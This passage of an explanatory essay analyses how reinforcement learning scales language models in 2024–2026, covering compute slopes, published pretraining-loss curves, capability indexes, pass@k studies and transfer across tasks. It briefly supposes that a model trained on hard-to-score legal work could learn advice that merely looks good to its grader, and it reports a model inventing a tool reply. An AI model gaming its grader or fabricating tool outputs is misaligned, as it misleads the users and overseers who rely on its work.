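R = a + b · log₁₀(C / 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b · log₁₀(C)

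The score is lower by 4b at every level of compute, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds b. A constant inefficiency therefore shifts the curve to the right without changing its slope. The curve would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

Ord agreed that the information argument was not quite the right shape to explain the slope, and suggested that growing episodes could account for part of it. While DeepSeek was training R1-Zero, the average attempt grew roughly in a straight line, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the length of an attempt is proportional to the number of steps so far, the cost of n steps is proportional to

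1 + 2 + 3 + … + n ≈ n² / 2

The number of steps therefore grows with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with compute as it would if attempts stayed the same length.

DeepSeek's figures give a somewhat weaker effect, because its attempts were already 500 tokens long when training began. Going from 800 steps to 8,000 would have taken about 51 times as many tokens rather than 100, which lowers the slope by about 40%. Even if the slope fell by a full half, matching 100 times more pretraining would take only 10,000 times more RL. The remaining factor of 100 in Ord's million has to come from the exchange rate between pretraining and inference. Ord offered the explanation tentatively and said it involved some fairly large assumptions.

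The answer matters because developers may be able to address the cause. If longer attempts flatten the curve, limiting their length should help, at least on tasks that don't require long answers. The same reader suspected that overfitting also contributed. While RL was cheap, developers could increase compute much more easily than write new tasks, so models may have trained too long on too few of them. As compute becomes the larger expense, it makes more sense to spend more on tasks, which should improve the slope. The reader guessed that matching 100 times more pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL, which has a clearer mechanism behind it than the millionfold estimate, though both are guesses.

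### The forecast and the models of 2026

Ord's forecast changed slightly between October 2025 and February 2026. In October he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from a further tenfold increase in RL, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The November preprint allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL. By February Ord thought that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and that developers could afford another tenfold increase after that. He told Tremlett and the other participants to expect slight slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing only from 2027. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, also predicted that progress on METR's tests would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending.

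Progress showed little sign of slowing in 2026, when models reached near-perfect scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities needed for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that models remained weaker at work requiring judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful.

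Progress did not stall in 2026, so if Ord was predicting that it would, he was wrong. But he had left room for one or two more jumps, and strong results alone aren't enough to calculate the slope, which is the gain in score per tenfold increase in compute. The leading developers have not published how much they increased compute. A 30-point gain from RL would mean a slope of 30 if the developer used ten times more compute, and 15 if it used a hundred times more.

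It is also unclear how much of the gain came from RL. Some of it may have come from the recent speed-up in pretraining that Cotra and Denain measured, and some from changes in inference. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving when they spend far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. Better base models may also have raised the return on RL. *Ring-Zero* (Zhou, 2026) applied RL to a model with a trillion parameters and found that the larger scale improved both sample efficiency and the performance ceiling. A slope measured on o1 might therefore have been accurate in 2024 but too low for later models.

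Ord's point about cost has held up better than the estimated slope. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warned that running every training stage after pretraining was rapidly becoming too expensive for most researchers.

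To measure the slope properly, a developer would have to train one base model with different amounts of RL, keep the method and answer length fixed, and publish the compute used. The leading companies have the data to do this. In his talk, Lambert used OpenAI's 2024 o1 chart to illustrate the returns to RL.

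## Where the gains of 2024 to 2026 came from

While scaling up RL, developers also improved pretraining, found more efficient methods and bought more chips. These sources of progress overlap, because a developer can improve either stage of training by using more compute or by using the same compute more efficiently. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that largely separate the contribution of pretraining from that of everything after it. They have disclosed much less about how much of the improvement came from extra compute.

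### The belief that pretraining had stalled

By the end of 2024 many people thought the gains from pretraining were running out. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said their next models had fallen short of expectations, and that all three companies were shifting attention to later stages of training and to inference. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* drew a similar conclusion from two large models that the companies had not released, OpenAI's Orion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its best version of o1, so it could presumably have sold a much better large model at a high price if it had one.

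*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* offers a different explanation, which is that more pretraining still worked but developers had found cheaper ways to improve a model. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and scored at least as well as the trend from earlier models predicted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better, partly because of better mid-training.

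The strongest claim for RL came from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) wrote that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. They said that all the gains in OpenAI's models over 18 months had come from RL and other training after pretraining.

The article says that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a good deal from pretraining over the same period, although people sometimes repeat the claim as if it covered the whole industry. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google spent less than 5% as much compute on post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining. The model came out in March 2025 and scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, slightly ahead of o1's 142.7. If the estimate is right, Google matched OpenAI's first reasoning model with relatively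 little RL.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, as part of a proposal that companies use loss to pace AI development. OpenAI had measured them all on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Neither RL nor longer reasoning affects the measurement. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that writing out a chain of thought does not lower a model's loss.

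If a model's average loss is L, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct next tokens is e^(−L). The table uses this formula to convert some of the published losses into probabilities.

| Base model behind | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
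| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, almost the same as o3. OpenAI may have built all three on one base model, which would explain the similarity, though different base models could also have similar losses. thezvi concludes from the full chart that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

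OpenAI published figures for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham analyzed them for METR by fitting two connected straight lines to loss against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the later rate, it would fall by about 0.12 in nine months. The same drop would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so it does not account for the steeper line.

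The ratio of seven between the two slopes is less certain than it looks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's range as about four to ten. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out code set is small, and Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. thezvi doubts Ord's explanation but raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 900. If the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the average loss is 0.90, but if it splits the file into 900 longer tokens, the average is 1.00 for an equally good prediction. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the figures don't correct for this, pretraining may have improved more in those years than the chart suggests.

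### A new pace or a backlog

Even if the measurements are right, the steep part of the curve may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that METR should have considered a simple explanation, that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it had a new model, code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied everything it had learned in the meantime and then used compute it had not been able to use well before. If so, the average over the whole period would better reflect OpenAI's normal pace. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year.

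Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in reply to OpenAI, are a useful check on OpenAI's. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) points out that only the slopes are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The loss therefore fell by 0.027 a year in the first period, 0.016 in the second and 0.043 in the third.

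机器之心 describes this curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. After April the loss fell nearly three times as fast as over the previous 22 months, but that is well short of sevenfold, even with an unreleased model included. The sharp break appears at the company that had struggled with pretraining, so gw's explanation seems to explain most of it better.

### Equal losses, unequal abilities

One way to estimate what later training adds is to compare the abilities of models with nearly the same pretraining loss. Kaplan did this with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

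Indexes of this kind have to compare models that took different tests, some of which have since become too easy. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a similar index of mathematics tests. It estimates the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. The success rate rises to 73% for a model one unit better and 88% for a model two units better. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

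Epoch AI's scale has no natural zero or maximum, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose by about 6 points a year among models that do not reason at length, and by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived.

The next table combines Anthropic's figures, as 机器之心 and oaoage report them, with the public index. The ranges are Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals.

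| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |

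o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, although the two models have the same loss. That gap is more than a year of progress at the faster rate. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better base model than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The public index agrees closely with Anthropic's, so these gaps do not depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. The exception is the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.6 Sonnet, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the public index.

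These comparisons measure the combined effect of everything after pretraining, including but not limited to RL. o1 also reasons at much greater length than GPT-4o, so some of its 15.5-point gain comes from inference compute, and there is no clean way to separate that share from the effect of training.

Comparing o1 with o3, which used about ten times as much RL compute, comes closer to isolating the effect of RL because both models reason at length. On Anthropic's index, o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1, and on the public one 4.4 points higher, though some of that gain may have come from better tasks or methods.

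GPT-4.5 shows that the base model mattered too. It wasn't a reasoning model, but it scored 10 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. It looked disappointing because OpenAI had already achieved a larger gain through reasoning, at a much lower training cost.

Anthropic's 2026 models show both kinds of improvement within a few months. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, Anthropic's index rose from 169.9 to 174.6 while the loss barely moved, from 0.250 to 0.248, so later training must account for most of that gain. Fable 5.2 added another 4.8 points, and the loss fell much further, to 0.237. Better pretraining probably contributed to this second gain, but Anthropic has not published a comparison that would show how much.

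### An estimate from open models

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used downloadable models to estimate how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Because their base models are public, Ivanov could measure every loss on the same text. The study, from November 2026, covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. It fits

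index = k − m · loss + c · time

where k is a constant, m is the gain in points from each unit by which the loss falls, and c is the number of points gained per year when the loss stays the same. The estimate for c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over this period, so about half of their progress would have happened without any fall in pretraining loss.

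Ivanov got much the same answer with code, web pages and other kinds of text. This weakens Ord's objection that measuring loss on code favors recent models, which train more heavily on it.

The 6.9 points still can't all be credited to RL, because they also include gains from longer reasoning. Developers of open models also often train them on solutions written by stronger models, which raises the score without any RL on the open models themselves. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, but in those too, neither pretraining nor later training accounts for nearly all the progress.

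### Why the index did not jump with the loss

If better pretraining matters this much, a sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI should have shown up clearly in measured ability. METR found no acceleration of that size in the capabilities index, according to 机器之心. A later METR note suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, stresses that this is a hypothesis and that METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, models may have improved steadily while the main cause changed from better use of long reasoning in 2024 and 2025 to better pretraining in 2026.

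Some of the effect may also have arrived late. If the index had kept rising at 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026, it would have reached about 168 in November, but the actual record that month was 174.

The earlier acceleration, in 2024, is easier to connect with RL. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, fitting each curve to early data and checking its predictions against later results. Progress sped up on three of the measures. The best fit for these used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with progress two to three times faster among reasoning models. There was no acceleration on the fourth, a programming test called WeirdML that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained for such conditions. If so, that would suggest targeted RL drove the gains on the other three,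 though WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. RL's contribution is still hard to isolate, because developers started using more RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

The timing also differs between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread, attributes the industry's acceleration in 2024 to OpenAI. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores support this. Anthropic's best model improved by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5.

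Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI helping with AI research. nostalgebraist asks whether it was instead the effect of large-scale RL, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. That would explain why each company sped up once, by a similar amount. But Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell over this period, and the company has not published how its RL compute grew, so the cause remains uncertain.

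### More compute or better methods

A fall in pretraining loss does not show whether the developer used more compute or used it better. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would largely settle the question. Without that, outsiders can only guess. Under the 2020 scaling law, a developer would need about 17 times as much compute to lower the loss from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 through compute alone. But between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, ten times more compute lowered the loss by only about 0.034, and at that rate the same improvement would take more than a thousand times as much. A developer might have managed a 17-fold increase by late 2026, but not a thousandfold one.

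Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities, so a model's total training compute has become a poor guide to its ability. Most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, as saying that many used far less. Anthropic has not published the compute for each model, so outsiders cannot calculate how much its efficiency improved.

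An outside estimate does exist. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the growth in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Efficiency here means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If C₀ is the compute needed today, the amount needed after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

A result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now, so a developer that kept its training runs the same size would still gain the equivalent of ten times as much compute about every 15 months.

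This greatly changes how much compute scaling would require. Ord's estimate of a millionfold increase in RL compute, for instance, assumes that the method stays the same. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, better methods would supply a factor of a million in just under eight years without any growth in compute. Efficiency may not keep improving at that rate, and it may not improve equally fast for RL and for pretraining.

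### Finding better methods takes compute too

Developers find more efficient methods mainly by running experiments. The Chinchilla and ScaleRL recipes both came from large sets of training runs. Companies run such experiments on every part of training and discard most of the resulting models. Kaplan therefore still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Compute also goes into RL and into generating synthetic data, which is training text written by models.

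Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes two ways a shortage of compute could slow the search. Researchers might have more ideas than they can test. Some of the best algorithms may also emerge, or show an advantage, only in large training runs. A modest example is the large-batch ScaleRL run, which had a higher ceiling than the standard run but would have done worse than it on a small budget.

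Neither problem seems to have been severe so far. Davidson estimates that additional research labor, including AI labor, has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without being held back by a shortage of compute. This rules out the most pessimistic views of the bottleneck, but a shortage could still appear.

OpenAI's largest gain of 2024 came from adding a new kind of training to an existing base model, and Anthropic reached the frontier in 2026 with some training runs of less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Critics and supporters alike call the scaling of AI "brute force", usually picturing one recipe and an ever-larger training run, but that picture fits these years badly. It does fairly describe the years from GPT-1 to GPT-4, when OpenAI mostly enlarged its pretraining runs.

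In their research, companies try many methods, often at considerable expense, and keep the ones that work. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on any single training run would not have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but a large cut in the company's total compute would probably have delayed the discoveries that made those models possible.

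## What RL teaches and how far it carries over

When RL raises a model's scores, the model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If RL only adds reliability, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and developers have to get new abilities some other way. A separate question is how far the gains from RL carry over to most paid work, which can't be scored the way a mathematics problem can.

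### Counting the problems a model can ever solve

A single attempt can't show whether a model is incapable of solving a problem or was unlucky. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A hypothetical test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one 20% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

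| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

With one attempt the trained model is more than four times as good. By 16 attempts the base model has overtaken it.

Nobody knows the true value of p, so researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

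pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. That is the chance that five attempts picked at random from the ten include a correct one.

### Base models given many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

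More training widened the gap. The next table follows a model with 7 billion parameters on competition problems held back from its training.

| RL steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, the base model eventually solved 23 of the 30 problems. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the solutions that the RL-trained version wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had taught no new reasoning and that the trained model's abilities remained "bounded by the base model". By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the success rate whatever the number of attempts.

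Lucky guesses could account for some of the base model's correct answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

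The small amount of training is a more serious limitation. These runs lasted a few hundred steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Some of the gaps are also tiny. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL methods, three finished very slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. They left open whether much more RL would change the result.

### Longer training and wider search

NVIDIA researchers replied later in 2025 with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps and reported that it learned to solve tasks the base model never solved, but progress then stalled. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the mathematics score rose from 60.1 to 61.7 between steps 2,000 and 3,000, but only to 62.0 after another 535 steps.

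In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) resumed training the stalled model with 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16. Its mathematics score rose to 63.7 and its programming score rose from 52.0 to 56.6. The full run took 394 hours on 64 GPUs, but the model had already surpassed the ProRL run on every measure after 98 hours.

They attribute the difference to correct solutions that the model doesn't happen to try. RL raises the probability of the correct attempts that are sampled. Because probabilities must add up to 1, correct solutions that aren't sampled can become less likely. A solution with a 1% chance of appearing is missing from 85% of groups of 16 attempts but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. Training with small groups therefore tends to favor common solutions and make rare ones less likely, which would also explain the losses that Yue and colleagues measured. The mathematical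 argument simplifies real training, since it covers only a single step and single tokens.

Rising average scores don't show whether a model has solved anything new. To check this, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in RL, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell and the gains were hidden.

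Most of the training could not have raised the number of problems solved within 256 attempts, because a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it within 256. More training on that problem only narrows the range of solutions the model tries. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, the success rate with one attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the success rate within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

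Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems where every attempt had failed, making those attempts less likely so that others became more likely. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the resulting model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Keeping the model's solutions varied made it slightly less accurate than the GRPO model when each had only one attempt.

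A little outside help can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of their ability, then trained them with RL, and repeated this for three rounds. Success within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Because a teacher supplied the new ideas, this is better evidence for combining imitation with RL than for RL alone.

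### Better odds or a new ability

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. On familiar tasks, RL adds little beyond reliability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterward, and found that the base model could solve every one within 64 attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL tasks were just within the model's reach.

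Cheng and colleagues, whose scaling fits came up earlier, found the same contrast within a single model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, then allowed it up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model must move boxes to their targets.

| Test | One attempt, before → after RL | 1,024 attempts, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
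| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

The two seemingly opposite AIME results at 1,024 attempts are mostly noise. Each is a change of two problems out of 30, and three of those four changes depended on one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts.

The BoxNet gain is much more robust. On one BoxNet problem, a Gemma model failed all 1,024 attempts before the mathematics training and succeeded 749 times after it. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 0.3%, so the failures don't prove that the ability was absent. But anyone using the model would regard a rise from below 0.3% to 73% as a new ability.

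Cheng and colleagues also sorted solutions to 240 questions by method, with 16 attempts per question. The Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different methods before RL and 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of its answers after RL used a method that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. Some of those methods were probably rare in the base model rather than new, since 16 attempts is a small sample.

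Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. If a task has 50 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.5% of the time. Raising each step to 99% raises the whole task to 61%. RL that made this improvement would let the model usually finish a task it had almost never finished before, without teaching it anything new about any single step.

A high pass@k is useful only if a person or program can identify the correct attempt. A program can test 256 pieces of code and pick out the one that works, but reading 256 legal briefs to find the sound one is impractical. When work is hard to check, an ability the base model shows once in 256 attempts is worth very little, and a customer would pay mostly for making it reliable. Yue and colleagues were right about short training on familiar problems, but their result is too narrow to set a general limit on RL.

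### From one subject to another

Cheng and colleagues also tested how mathematics training affected abilities it did not target. The results differed greatly between the two models, although both trained on the same 48,000 problems.

| Test | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
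| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 29.4 → 21.0 | 27.3 → 25.6 |

Some of the losses came from new behaviors. Long, self-directed work helps with mathematics but can hurt performance on other tasks. One ToolUse question called for five facts about axolotls. Before RL, the Qwen model made the single correct request to the software. Afterward, it made the same request, but then generated a made-up reply and repeated the request, and the grader marked it wrong.

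Imitation did more damage than RL to the models' performance outside mathematics. When Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger model, its 2024 AIME score reached 63%, nearly twice what RL achieved, but its score on a set of science questions fell from 42% to zero. The Gemma model, trained on the same solutions, got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics.

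RL therefore seems to preserve other abilities better than imitation does, without reliably improving them. Adding programming problems to the RL raised the Qwen model's planning score further, to 72.1, but lowered its ToolUse score further, to 20.6. Frontier developers train on far more kinds of task, which may prevent many of these losses. Still, a gain in one subject doesn't necessarily bring gains in others.

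### Tasks that can't start over

Mathematics and programming have another advantage besides automatic checking. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts cheaply and in parallel, each from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to their own copy of a software project. They can't all practice the same purchase on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them.

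Patel's main evidence is that AI had been slow to learn to use ordinary websites and applications, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Other factors could also explain the slow progress. As Patel acknowledges, models see much less good visual material than text during pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Developers can build imitation versions of Gmail or Slack for agents to practice on. Building them has been laborious, but Patel expects coding models to take over the work, in which case computer use may improve quickly.

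Other work is much harder to copy. The table applies Patel's two conditions to a few examples.

| Task | Can a program or a clear outcome settle success? | Can developers rerun it cheaply from the same start? |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a competition problem | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a feature to a software project | Mostly | Yes |
| Writing a good essay | No | Yes |
| Winning a court case | Yes, eventually | No |
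| Building a profitable company | Yes, after years | No |

An election is easy to score because a candidate either wins or loses. But nobody can rerun the campaign a thousand times to find out which speech mattered, and by the next election the voters and opponents have changed. RL researchers regard learning in a changing world without restarts as an unsolved problem. It requires learning a lot from each attempt, which is where RL is weakest.

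According to Patel, AI companies are betting that they can avoid the problem. If a model practices on enough tasks that can be rerun, it may acquire general skills, such as planning, recovering from mistakes and learning quickly within a session, and then use them in politics or business. Patel treats this as an open question but sees a hint against it in a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a model trained on short texts may do worse on long ones. This is weak evidence, as Patel partly admits, because it concerns the length of the text and not the kind of work.

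Researchers who train these models are somewhat more hopeful. In a September discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge says AI is unlikely to master every benchmark and still disappoint in the real world, because RL already generalizes to some extent in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, says each new model amazes people and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so", as users run into places where its judgment is weak or it can't check its own work. He doesn't know how many more times this will happen.

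### Tasks that are hard to score

Pachocki expects RL to bring large improvements in medicine, law and finance too. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an interview from early 2026, he argues that tasks that are hard to score have much in common with tasks that take a long time. A mathematics problem that takes a year has a clear test of success at the end, but the test doesn't show what to do on the first day. To make progress, a model has to judge whether unfinished work is promising. Pretraining already gives it some ability to do this, and Pachocki hopes RL can build on that.

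If he is right, training on ever longer checkable tasks would also teach the judgment that uncheckable work requires. But the comparison has a weak point, because in mathematics the final result eventually exposes bad judgment along the way, whereas legal advice may never be tested that way. A model could therefore learn to produce advice that merely looks good to whoever grades it.

Pachocki reported "very encouraging signs" from scaling RL in more general fields but gave no figures. He also sees a definite transfer from mathematics to AI research. He mentions that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians, but this is evidence about people, who bring much more than mathematics to the job. For medical research, Pachocki thinks a model may have to run experiments and learn from the results, which would involve the slow, unrepeatable attempts that worry Patel.

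In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This doesn't directly contradict Pachocki, because skills can carry over while the gap widens. Suppose they did, and success rose from 50% to 95% on verifiable tasks and from 30% to 45% on open-ended ones. The gap would still grow from 20 points to 50.

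The size of the gap between models' performance on open-ended work and on mathematics and code is uncertain, because work that is hard to score in training is also hard to score in a test. METR's finding that models remained weaker at work requiring judgment is consistent with a large gap. The evidence so far favors partial transfer, with models improving at open-ended work, but more slowly than in these two fields.

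### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

AI has most clearly exceeded expectations in mathematics. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) recalls predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

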